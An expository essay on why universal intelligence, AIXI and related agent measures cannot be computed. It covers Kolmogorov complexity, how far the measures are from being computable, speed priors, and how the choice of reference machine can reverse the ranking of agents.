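# Measures of intelligence and agency that cannot be computed

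## What the definitions say and what they are for

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence for machines. It scores every possible agent by roughly the reward it could expect to collect across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer program can calculate this score. Nor can any program compute AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest on the definition, or several related measures of intelligence and of agency (whether, or how far, a system pursues a goal). People still cite these definitions, rank systems by them, and use them to argue about what very capable machines would do. Whether these uses are justified depends on what a definition states and what people are using it for.

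In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who was studying how to predict sequences of symbols, published a way of giving every computable hypothesis some probability before seeing the evidence. A year later Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Marcus Hutter combined both ideas with decision theory in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which described the agent he later named AIXI. His doctoral student Shane Legg then reasoned that if AIXI is an ideal agent, the theory behind it should yield a measure of how intelligent any other agent is. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) described that measure in two pages, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave the full account.

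### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter started from existing definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts. These differed in detail but had much in common, which Legg and Hutter summarized in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn this into a formula, they had to define "agent", "goal", "environment" and "wide range" precisely.

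In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. A policy, π, is any rule that maps the history so far to the next action. It could be a learning algorithm, a lookup table or a person pressing buttons. The environment, μ, is a rule that maps the history to the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may do better, and an agent that keeps count of the results will learn this.

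Reward defines the goal. A tester cannot rely on a machine to understand instructions, any more than on a dog, so the tester rewards the right behaviour, as an animal trainer does. The agent always aims for more reward, but what earns reward differs from one environment to the next. Legg and Hutter point out a drawback of this approach when they discuss tests on animals. An agent has to discover the task as well as perform it, and the tester cannot tell from a poor score which of the two went wrong.

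V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ. Over an endless future, totals are hard to compare because the ranking of two agents can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another spends 80 cycles exploring at 0.2 per cycle before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. They draw level at cycle 640, and the explorer leads from then on. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted just one. They instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Any preference for early or late reward is then part of the environment. The coin game at a dollar a round does not qualify unless its prizes shrink fast enough to keep the total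 within that limit.

They took the wide range to be every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. This includes random environments, since a program can output a probability of one half for heads even though it cannot predict the coin toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight.

Their weighting follows Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already use this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), measures how complicated a string x is by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed universal Turing machine. Choosing this reference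 machine amounts to choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long string of coin-toss results almost always has high complexity, because few long strings have a program much shorter than themselves. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, though that constant can matter a great deal when the programs are short.

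K(μ) is likewise the length of the shortest description of an environment, and the environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior. The halving comes from Solomonoff's version, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes as the probability that a universal machine produces a given output when fair coin flips determine its program. The chance of flipping one particular program of n bits is 2^(−n), so short programs turn up far more often than long ones.

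The formula is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every admissible environment μ. The weights add up to at most 1, and so does Υ. They depend on how long it takes to describe an environment and take no account of how hard it is to do well there. An environment with elaborate machinery that pays full reward whatever the agent does is complex and also very easy. It gets the same tiny weight as an equally elaborate one in which hardly anybody earns anything.

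### Two agents in three environments

A toy case shows how strongly the weights affect the result. Only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 8 bits, and two agents earn the following rewards in them.

| Shortest program | Weight | A earns | A's share of Υ | B earns | B's share of Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.1250 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.6 | 0.0750 |
| 5 bits | 0.0313 | 0.2 | 0.0063 | 0.9 | 0.0281 |
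| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.0035 |
| Sum | | | 0.119 | | 0.107 |

Agent A scores higher because it leads in the environment that carries most of the weight. Even if B earned a perfect 1.0 in both of the other environments, it would still lose, 0.110 to 0.119. Yet most people would call B the more general agent, since its unweighted average is 0.8 against A's 0.4 and it does respectably in every environment.

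The result is also fragile. If the shortest program for the simplest environment were 4 bits long instead of 3, B would win by 0.069 to 0.063. The three weights add up to only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so the environments missing from the table could easily determine the winner in the full sum.

Legg and Hutter use the same weights to reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, excels at chess but earns almost no reward in any other environment. Chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, which leaves Deep Blue with a very low Υ. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. Both results follow correctly from the formula. Υ penalises a specialist whose specialty takes a long program to describe much more than one whose specialty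 is very simple. As agent A shows, a high Υ does not necessarily mean that an agent is good at many things.

### Why no program computes K

The obvious way to find K(x) is to run every program in order of length until one prints x and stops. This search can get stuck because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones they are, a result known as the halting problem. A short program that has been running for a year may still print x and stop, or it may run forever, and K(x) remains unknown until we can tell which.

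No program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one did. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. That longer program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that by definition needs more than a billion, which is a contradiction. (If the K-computing program were itself enormous, a bigger target would give the same contradiction, because writing down a bigger number takes very few extra bits.) Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists.

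### AIXI

AIXI is the policy that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it on one line. In cycle k of a life that lasts m cycles, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program q that would have produced the given observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions, and it weights each program by its length ℓ(q). The square bracket contains the total reward from now until cycle m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" describe a search through possible futures. For each action, AIXI averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, assumes it will then take the best action, averages again, and so on to cycle m. A chess program looks ahead in much the same way, except that it considers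 an opponent's moves where AIXI averages over chance outcomes.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs that its observations contradict. If it considered only the three environments in the table, and all three were deterministic, it would start with 78 per cent of its belief on the 3-bit program and plan mainly for that. When an observation contradicted the 3-bit program, AIXI would rule it out and raise its belief in the 5-bit program to 89 per cent. The real AIXI does this with infinitely many programs.

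AIXI has the highest possible Υ by construction. Υ(π) is the expected reward of policy π in an environment drawn at random from the universal prior, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximizes this expectation. (Hutter's formula weights programs by their length, whereas Υ weights environments by their complexity K. The length of the shortest program for an environment equals its complexity, give or take a constant, so he treats the difference as unimportant.) Hutter first defined an ordering of policies by expected reward under the universal prior, with AIXI at the top, and Legg and Hutter later derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's top score therefore shows only that the two definitions fit together, and is no evidence that Υ measures intelligence. In his 2003 exposition, Hutter listed "optimal by construction" as one way to regard AIXI, and said he believed his ordering was reliable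 for intelligence but had no proof.

A policy with the best average performance can still fail completely in particular environments. Hutter illustrates this with two environments in which the first action decides everything. In one, action 0 brings full reward forever and action 1 brings none; in the other, the reverse is true. Any policy that does not know which environment it faces, including AIXI, must pick an action that brings no reward in one of them. Hutter did show that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This property is called Pareto optimality, and he regarded it as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

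### Uncomputable and intractable

AIXI is both uncomputable and intractable, two problems that people tend to confuse. It is uncomputable because no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. It is intractable because, even where a program would eventually find the answer, the computation required grows too fast for any case of practical size. Legg and Hutter remark that even if K were known, searching through possible futures would be infeasible. With ten possible actions and ten possible replies in each cycle, looking twenty cycles ahead means searching 10^40 futures.

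Hutter also built a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only policies that fit in l bits and run for at most t steps per cycle. It is still impractical, because its running time is of the order of t · 2^l. Even when l is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far too little for any interesting program, 2^l is about 10^301. In 2012 Hutter still described AIXItl as "computationally intractable".

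Intractable problems and uncomputable quantities have different remedies. An engineer can solve small cases of an intractable problem exactly and use better algorithms or faster machines to reach somewhat larger ones. No hardware helps in that way with an uncomputable quantity. Anyone who needs a number must either accept an estimate of unknown accuracy or switch to a computable quantity and show that it still measures what the original was meant to measure. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with Leonid Levin's measure, which counts running time as well as program length.

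### A number, a ranking, a guide

People who use these definitions usually want a number for a given system, a ranking of two systems, or guidance for a design or an argument. A definition can be useless for one of these purposes but adequate for another.

The number Υ is the most demanding of the definitions. Legg and Hutter say that it is a definition and cannot serve directly as a test. A test, they suggest, might generate environment programs at random, run the agent in each, and combine the scores with weights that depend on program length. They expected such a procedure to have flaws that the definition lacks. They argue against defining intelligence as whatever the practical test measures, using an analogy with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity. Nobody can check this, so in practice people run a battery of statistical tests. If the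 battery were the definition, anyone could build a perfectly regular sequence designed to pass it, and that sequence would count as random. They argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. This is a good reason not to confuse a test score with Υ, but it doesn't show that any particular score is close to Υ.

We can sometimes rank two agents without knowing either one's Υ. Legg and Hutter first improve their table-keeping learner by letting it remember the last two cycles, so that it can do well in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one. Then they let it plan two steps ahead. This helps on a playground slide, where climbing gives no reward now but a large one in the next cycle, while resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately. They argue that each new agent must have a higher Υ than its predecessor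 because it can exploit all the same regularities and more.

The claim that a learner with a longer memory "can exploit more regularities" does not yet prove that its sum is larger. Such a learner spreads its experience over a larger table and so learns more slowly. If it loses reward that way in the simplest environments, the loss will count heavily, because those environments have the largest weights. The ordering may well hold anyway. They concede that such comparisons are usually hard to establish for more complex agents. They would not commit themselves even for human beings, and wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms.

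A definition can offer guidance without giving a number or a ranking, provided an engineer or a philosopher can learn from the ideal something about systems that can exist. Hutter calls AIXI a "gold standard" at which practical programs should aim. He also offers it as a precise statement of the problem. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, he observes in the 2003 exposition, but it would not by itself produce a machine that can drive a car or survive in the wild, because nobody has said precisely what those problems are. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, was more reserved. He wrote that the theory had so far been used mainly to study the properties of super intelligent machines mathematically, and that no attempt to scale it down had yielded practical algorithms that mainstream researchers adopted. Hutter had raised the same doubt in 2003 about his ordering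 of policies, asking how useful it would be for comparing agents of middling ability and how it could help anyone build a more intelligent system that runs in reasonable time.

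## Working out how far a definition is from being computable

Some uncomputable quantities are harder to approximate than others, and this affects how they can be used. The halting problem is one of the easier cases. A procedure can start with the answer "it never stops", run the program, and change the answer to "it stops" if the program halts. The procedure changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct. But while the answer is still "it never stops", nobody can tell whether it is final.

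Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is approachable from above. A procedure can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. That length can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x). Other quantities are approachable from below, through estimates that can only rise. A quantity approachable from both sides is computable, because the gap between the two estimates bounds the error and can be made as small as we like.

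Limit computable quantities are further from being computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but the estimates can move up and down on the way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

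| Level | What a program can deliver | What the user knows on stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Estimates of any chosen precision | The size of the error |
| Approachable from below or above | Estimates that only rise or only fall | A bound on one side |
| Limit computable | Estimates that converge | Neither a bound nor the size of the error |
| Beyond limit computable | No estimates that converge in every case | Nothing reliable |

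### Counting "there exists" and "for all"

Logicians place a definition on this scale by writing it out in full and looking for the phrases "there exists" and "for all". "Program p stops" means that there exists a number of steps t after which p has stopped. Anyone can check a particular t by running p for t steps, and the only difficulty is that t has no upper limit. "Program p never stops" means that for all t, p is still running after t steps. "Program p stops on every input" needs both phrases, because it means that for all inputs i, there exists a t such that p has stopped on input i after t steps.

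Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" moves a statement one level up the arithmetical hierarchy. Phrases with a fixed limit, such as "for all inputs up to a million", do not count, because a program can check every case. Neighbouring phrases of the same kind count as one.

Σ usually marks statements that begin with "there exists" and Π those that begin with "for all", with a subscript for the number of alternating phrases. "Program p stops" is Σ₁, "p never stops" is Π₁ and "p stops on every input" is Π₂. A statement with both a Σ form and a Π form with n phrases is Δₙ. Computable statements are Δ₁ and limit computable ones are Δ₂, the highest level that an ordinary program can approach. Anything higher requires an imaginary machine with a built-in solution to the halting problem.

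The same method works for a score f(x) when applied to the statement "f(x) is greater than q", where q is any fraction. If this statement is Σ₁, then f is approachable from below, because a search will eventually confirm the statement for every q below the true score.

### The universal prior

The universal prior of a string x is the chance that a program written by coin flips prints something beginning with x. It can be approximated from below. The procedure described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−n) to the estimate whenever a program of n bits finishes printing x. If a 12-bit program finishes first, the estimate is 1/4096. If a 7-bit program finishes an hour later, it adds 32/4096, making the estimate 33 times as large. The earlier estimate was a correct lower bound, but no one could have predicted the increase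 from it.

Leike also proves that no program can compute the prior exactly. If one could, we could use it to write an endless sequence of zeros and ones, always choosing the next symbol with the lower prior probability. Each symbol would at least halve the sequence's prior probability, so after t symbols it would be at most 2^(−t). But the program that writes this sequence has a fixed length, say 500 bits, so every opening stretch of the sequence must have a prior probability of at least 2^(−500). After 501 symbols, these two bounds contradict each other.

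The predicted probability that y follows x is the prior probability of x followed by y, divided by the prior probability of x. We can approximate both priors from below, but the estimated ratio rises when the estimate of the numerator increases and falls when the estimate of the denominator increases. The ratio is limit computable, but Leike shows that it cannot be approximated only from below or only from above.

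A small change to a definition can move it further from being computable. Some programs print x and then nothing more. It seems natural to leave them out, since they make no further predictions. This means counting a program only if, for every n, there is a step by which it has printed n symbols. Leike proves that on some reference machines the resulting prior is not limit computable. Another common adjustment, rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one, leaves the prior limit computable.

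### Ties between actions

AIXI is harder to approximate than the prior because it has to turn its estimates into a choice of action. Leike and Hutter first show that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine, using an argument like the one about the endless sequence. The argument uses an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does exactly what AIXI would do, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be computable too. AIXI would then learn how the environment works and deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

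Whether AIXI is limit computable depends on two further obstacles. One is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. If their expected rewards differ, sufficiently good estimates will eventually rank the actions correctly and continue to do so. If they are equal, the ranking may keep changing, and an agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one.

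Leike and Hutter prove that ties can be this hard by constructing an environment with two actions. The first action always gives full reward. The second action's reward depends on which of infinitely many variants of the environment the agent is in, and the agent does not know which. For example, suppose that in variant i the second action gives full reward if program p stops on input i, and nothing otherwise. Every variant has positive probability, so the two actions tie exactly when p stops on every input. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the second action, it chooses that action exactly when p stops on every input. Whether p does so is a Π₂ question, which no converging procedure can answer for all programs.

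The example depends on the tie-breaking rule. With the opposite rule, the agent would take the certain reward. Changing the rule does not solve the problem with exact optimality in general, because swapping the two actions produces an environment that is equally troublesome for the opposite rule.

The remedy is to accept any policy whose expected reward is within a small amount ε of the best. Leike and Hutter estimate the value of each action to within ε/2 and choose the action with the highest estimate. It no longer matters whether two values are exactly equal, because either action is good enough in a tie or near-tie. The tolerance ε can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent loses very little expected reward.

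### Rewards that count only if the agent survives

The other obstacle comes from how Hutter originally defined expected reward over an endless future. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that eventually stop replying, and no algorithm can find and remove all of them. Leike and Hutter informally describe such a program as an environment that ends.

The original definition, called iterative, takes the expected total reward over all histories that reach a distant cycle m, then takes the limit as m goes to infinity. If a history ends before cycle m, the rewards the agent received in it don't count. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the iterative definition A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.01, so the agent takes B and gives up 99 per cent of the reward it could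 have had.

This definition is also harder to compute. As m increases, the expected total can rise because more rewards come in, or fall because more histories have ended. Saying that the final value exceeds q means that for every cycle there is a later one at which the total exceeds q, which is again a Π₂ statement.

Leike and Hutter replace the iterative definition with a recursive one, which counts each reward when it arrives and weights it by the probability that the history gets that far. Action A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.01, as they should be. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the risk outweighs the larger reward. A safe action pays 1 per cycle, while a risky one has an even chance of paying 2 or ending the environment before it pays anything. If rewards in successive cycles are weighted by 1/2, 1/4,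 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

Since rewards are never negative, the recursive total never decreases as m increases. This removes the extra "for all" quantifier and makes the value limit computable. If we also allow the small tolerance ε, we get a version of AIXI that is limit computable on every reference machine.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
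|---|---|---|
| Endless future, iterative value | Not limit computable on some reference machines | Not limit computable on some reference machines |
| Endless future, recursive value | Uncomputable; limit computability open | Limit computable |
| Fixed lifetime of m cycles | Uncomputable; limit computability open | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter's theorems are more specific than their summary, which says that AIXI is not limit computable. The negative results in the top row are for reference machines built for the purpose. For the exactly optimal policies in the other two rows, Leike and Hutter prove that no program computes these policies and that the policies are at most one level above limit computable (Δ₃). In the environment with the troublesome tie, an exactly optimal policy can be impossible for any converging procedure to compute, but this does not show the same for AIXI, which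 averages over all environments. Hutter's one-line formula for AIXI has a fixed lifetime, so it belongs in the bottom row, and the survival problem does not affect its place on the scale.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be limit computable to guide practical research, and the repaired version meets that standard. However, the user still gets no bound on the error in its current output. The program might recommend one action after a year of running, then change its recommendation an hour later because a short program has finished. The theorem guarantees that these changes eventually stop, but it does not show when they have.

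### Scoring one policy and finding the best

Finding a particular agent's Υ does not require AIXI's policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the expected reward of any fixed computable policy in AIXI's weighted mixture of environments can be approximated from below if rewards are never negative and later rewards are suitably discounted.

They show that the best achievable expected reward can also be approximated from below. A program can work through all policies in parallel, improving its lower bound for each and keeping track of the highest bound so far. This highest bound rises towards the optimal value. However, the policy it belongs to may keep changing, so an agent cannot work out what to do next just from increasingly accurate estimates of the optimal value.

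The theorem depends on both of its conditions. If rewards can be negative, an estimate can fall as it includes more of the future. Once the agent has a history, its expected reward from then on is a ratio, like a prediction from the universal prior, and often can no longer be approximated from below.

Wyeth and Hutter do not prove that Υ is approachable from below. Their mixture includes environments that may stop replying, whereas Legg and Hutter's sum includes only environments with computable probabilities whose total reward never exceeds 1. To check that an environment program meets this limit, one must show that the total stays within it for every possible history. A search that has found no violation so far does not show this. The theorem therefore applies to a quantity closely related to Υ, and exactly how far Υ itself is from being computable remains unsettled.

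Even if we could approximate Υ from below, that would not be enough to rank two agents. Suppose a long computation shows that agent A scores at least 0.20 and agent B at least 0.05. B could still be the better agent, because the computation may not yet have included some environment in which B does well. To be sure that A is better, we would need an upper bound below 0.20 on B's score.

### Charging for running time

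A different approach is to change the definition so that slow programs count for less. This removes the cause of the halting problem, because a program that runs long enough becomes too expensive to matter, whether or not it would eventually stop. Levin complexity does this for single strings. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

Kt(x) = min over p of [ |p| + log t(p, x) ]

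where |p| is the length of program p in bits, t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x, and the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose a 20-bit program prints x in 2^40 steps, about a trillion, and a 35-bit program does it in 2^10, or 1,024. The first costs 20 + 40 = 60 and the second 35 + 10 = 45. Kolmogorov complexity goes by the first program and Levin complexity by the second. The charge for time is quite gentle, since a program that runs a thousand times longer pays only ten more bits.

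A search in phases finds Kt to within one bit. In phase i, every program of n bits, for n up to i, gets 2^(i−n) steps. The 35-bit program gets its 1,024 steps in phase 45 and prints x. No earlier phase found a program that prints x, so none exists whose length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 44 or less, and Kt must lie between 44 and 45. No comparable search does this for K. The first k phases take a total of 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps, which is 18,434 for ten phases, about 40 million for twenty and about 3 × 10^15 for forty-five.

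Replacing K with Levin's measure, as Legg and Hutter suggest, would make the complexity term computable. It would not by itself make Υ computable, because calculating Υ would still require summing over infinitely many environments and working out the expected reward in each.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same idea to the universal prior. His speed prior, proposed in 2002, favours strings that are fast to compute. As he explains in *The New AI*, it follows from the postulate that the total probability of all strings that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t. If t is a thousand times longer, the upper limit on this probability is a thousand times lower.

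Filan and colleagues worked out how much computation such a prior requires and how well it predicts. They compared Schmidhuber's version with one of their own, in which a program of n bits that takes t steps contributes 2^(−n)/t. In Schmidhuber's version the contribution is roughly 2^(−2n)/t, so length reduces a program's contribution more.

| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | Filan and colleagues' version |
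|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate it for a string of n symbols | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
| Polynomial time enough for every string? | No | No |
| Errors on a deterministic sequence that a program generates in polynomial time | Grow at most like log n | Grow at most like log n |
| Guarantee for random sequences | Open | Yes, if the probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time |

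Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and computer scientists generally treat it as the limit of what is practical. Doubly exponential growth is far faster than exponential growth. When n is 20, 2^n is about a million, while 2^(2^n) has more than 300,000 digits.

Both versions are computable, but their guarantees cover only sequences that a program can generate, or whose probabilities it can estimate, in polynomial time, whereas Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence. This limitation may matter little for most practical purposes, but a user who substitutes a speed prior for the universal prior should say so.

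The speed priors cannot be computed in polynomial time, for the same reason that the universal prior is uncomputable. If one could, we could use it to generate, in polynomial time, a sequence that always contradicts its predictions, although it is supposed to learn every sequence that can be generated in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues conclude more generally that a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in a computability class of this kind cannot belong to that class. Faster computers or cleverer programming will not get around this, so a predictor that needs less computation has to learn less.

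### What AIXItl costs

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, limits the agent instead of the environments. It restricts the agent's programs to l bits and t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of expected reward. AIXItl considers only programs that it has proved never overestimate this reward, and it takes the action proposed by the one with the highest current estimate. Wyeth and Hutter mention that approachability from below helps to prove that AIXItl converges to the ideal, though this also depends on the strength of the proof system.

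AIXItl takes about t · 2^l steps per cycle, which is impractical even for programs of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve characters of text. At that length, 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30, so if each program gets just 1,000 steps, a single action takes about 10^33 steps. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need around 40 million years to choose that action. Ten more bits would multiply the time by 1,024. The agents that people have built approximate AIXI in other ways.

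### Classifying a new definition

Someone who has been handed a new definition can usually find its place on the scale without proving a theorem, as follows.

1. Decide what the definition has to deliver. A score for one given system, a comparison of two systems and a choice of the best policy can sit at different levels, so treat them separately.
2. Write the claim out in full, for instance as "the score is greater than q", and mark each "there exists" and "for all" that has no fixed limit. Words such as "eventually", "always", "shortest" and "optimal" usually conceal one.
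3. Count the alternations. With no unlimited phrase, the definition is computable. A single "there exists" makes a score approachable from below, and a single "for all" makes it approachable from above. With two alternating phrases, it is limit computable if an equivalent version exists with the phrases in the opposite order.
4. Look for exact ties, ratios, negative rewards and conditions that must hold forever. Check whether a small tolerance or a different way of adding up rewards would remove the problem.
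5. If the definition turns out to be computable, work out the number of steps for a case of realistic size.

The count in step 3 gives only an upper bound on how hard a definition is to compute, since a better formulation may have a lower count. To show that the definition is that hard to compute, one has to prove that anyone who could evaluate it could also solve a problem already known to be that hard.

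Suppose a system counts as capable if it eventually earns a reward in every environment on an infinite list. This definition has the Π₂ form, "for all environments, there exists a cycle at which the system earns a reward". Deciding whether a system meets it can be as hard as that form allows. For example, suppose environment i gives its first reward when program p stops on input i, whatever the system does. The system is then capable exactly when p stops on every input, and no converging procedure can settle that for every p. If the definition instead required a reward within 1,000 cycles in each of the first million environments, "for all" and "there exists" would each cover a fixed, finite range. A tester could then settle the matter in at most a billion cycles, provided that every environment always replies and involves no chance.

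## Choosing the reference machine

K and Υ both depend on which universal machine serves as the reference. For K, the invariance theorem limits how much this matters. Suppose machine U can run programs written for machine V once it has read a translator of 200 bits. If V prints x from a program of n bits, then U prints x from the translator followed by the same program, a total of n + 200 bits. In symbols,

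K_U(x) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(x)

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest translator. A second translator, for running U's programs on V, gives a limit in the other direction. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than the longer of the two translators, whatever x is.

That translator can be very long. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller imagines a string of a million coin-toss results. On a natural machine, the string almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its universal prior is about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine that prints this string when its input is 0. When the input begins with 1, it runs the rest as the natural machine would. The second machine is universal because it can do anything the natural machine does with one extra bit of input, but it gives the string a prior of at least one half.

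### Predicting a sequence and scoring an agent

The choice of reference machine matters little for predicting a long sequence. If a program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most about K errors on it, so a 200-bit translator adds only about 200 errors to the limit. That is negligible over a million symbols, but over 100 symbols the limit is useless, because the predictor could get every symbol wrong without exceeding it.

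The constant never becomes negligible in Υ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a change of 10 bits can alter the weight by a factor of 1,024, and a change of 200 bits by a factor of about 10^60. Longer testing does not help because, as Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, on any machine a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score.

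The example with three environments shows that even a small change of reference machine can matter. Suppose a new machine swaps the shortest program lengths of the first two environments and changes nothing else.

| Old cost | New cost | New weight | A earns | A's share of Υ | B earns | B's share of Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 5 bits | 0.0313 | 0.9 | 0.0281 | 0.6 | 0.0188 |
| 5 bits | 3 bits | 0.1250 | 0.2 | 0.0250 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
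| 8 bits | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.0035 |
| Sum | | | | 0.054 | | 0.135 |

Agent A led by 0.119 to 0.107 before the change of reference machine. Agent B now leads by 0.135 to 0.054, although both agents behave exactly as before and no complexity has changed by more than 2 bits.

A large enough lead would survive such a change. If complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, A's score can fall by a factor of 2^c while B's rises by the same factor, so A is sure to stay ahead only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times B's. That is 16 times for c = 2 and about a million times for c = 10. A lead of a million may be impossible, because some environment gives full reward whatever the agent does. If that environment has a program of 20 bits or fewer, every agent scores at least about a millionth. No agent scores more than 1, so for c = 10 the invariance theorem could not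 guarantee any agent's lead.

### Too much weight on one environment, or too little on any

According to Hibbard, Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of machine could affect the ranking of agents, and they discussed limiting the machine's complexity. But he says they also held that one could simply pick a machine, since K varies only by a constant between machines. Hibbard proved that some restriction on the machine is necessary.

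His proof starts with an ordinary reference machine and any environment μ. A new machine runs μ when the program is the single bit 1. If a program begins with eleven zeros, the machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would. If a program begins with one to ten zeros and then a 1, the machine never halts. The new machine is universal, though the ordinary machine's programs each need eleven extra bits to run on it. But μ has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 2^(−11), or about 0.0005. An agent's Υ is therefore half its reward in μ plus a negligible remainder. If μ is a series of chess games, Deep Blue gets close to the highest possible score and easily outscores the table-keeping learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

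Weighting environments equally fails for a different reason: it can give every agent the same score. Hibbard describes a finite environment as a table that lists the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. He gives equal weight to all tables with the same number of states, and includes only environments that never return to an earlier state. Every agent's score is then exactly the average of the possible rewards.

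To see why, suppose the possible rewards are 0 and 1. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 at some entry in its table, there is another that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. An agent that reaches this entry has never been in that state before, so it has behaved the same way in both environments, and its average reward at that entry over the pair is 1/2. The same holds for every entry, so every agent scores 1/2. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for optimization algorithms. Hibbard defends the ban on repeated states by arguing that the physical universe obeys it because of the second law of thermodynamics. He concludes from the result that a useful measure must favour environments whose past helps an agent predict their future.

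### The dogmatic prior

Hibbard's machine distorts agents' scores. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that a badly chosen machine can also make AIXI behave stupidly.

The construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments. It adds a copy of the mixture that behaves exactly like the original as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, the copy gives no reward from then on, an outcome called hell. Since π is computable, the copy is a legitimate environment, and a universal prior can give it almost all the weight as long as every other environment keeps a little. The version in Leike's thesis gives the copy weight 1 − ε and the original mixture weight ε.

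Suppose ε is 0.001 and AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 from following π, in both the original mixture and the copy. Some other action would bring the full reward of 1 in the original but nothing in the copy. Because the original has probability 0.001 and the copy 0.999, the expected reward of that action is 0.001. AIXI therefore follows π, and will continue to do so as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.001 from π.

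Experience does not correct this, because the original and the copy predict exactly the same observations for an agent that follows π. The odds are still 999 to 1 after a million cycles. AIXI could find out which is true only by deviating from π, and it calculates that this is not worth the risk. Its estimate of the reward from its own policy does converge to the true value, but it may never learn the value of the actions it does not take. A sequence predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

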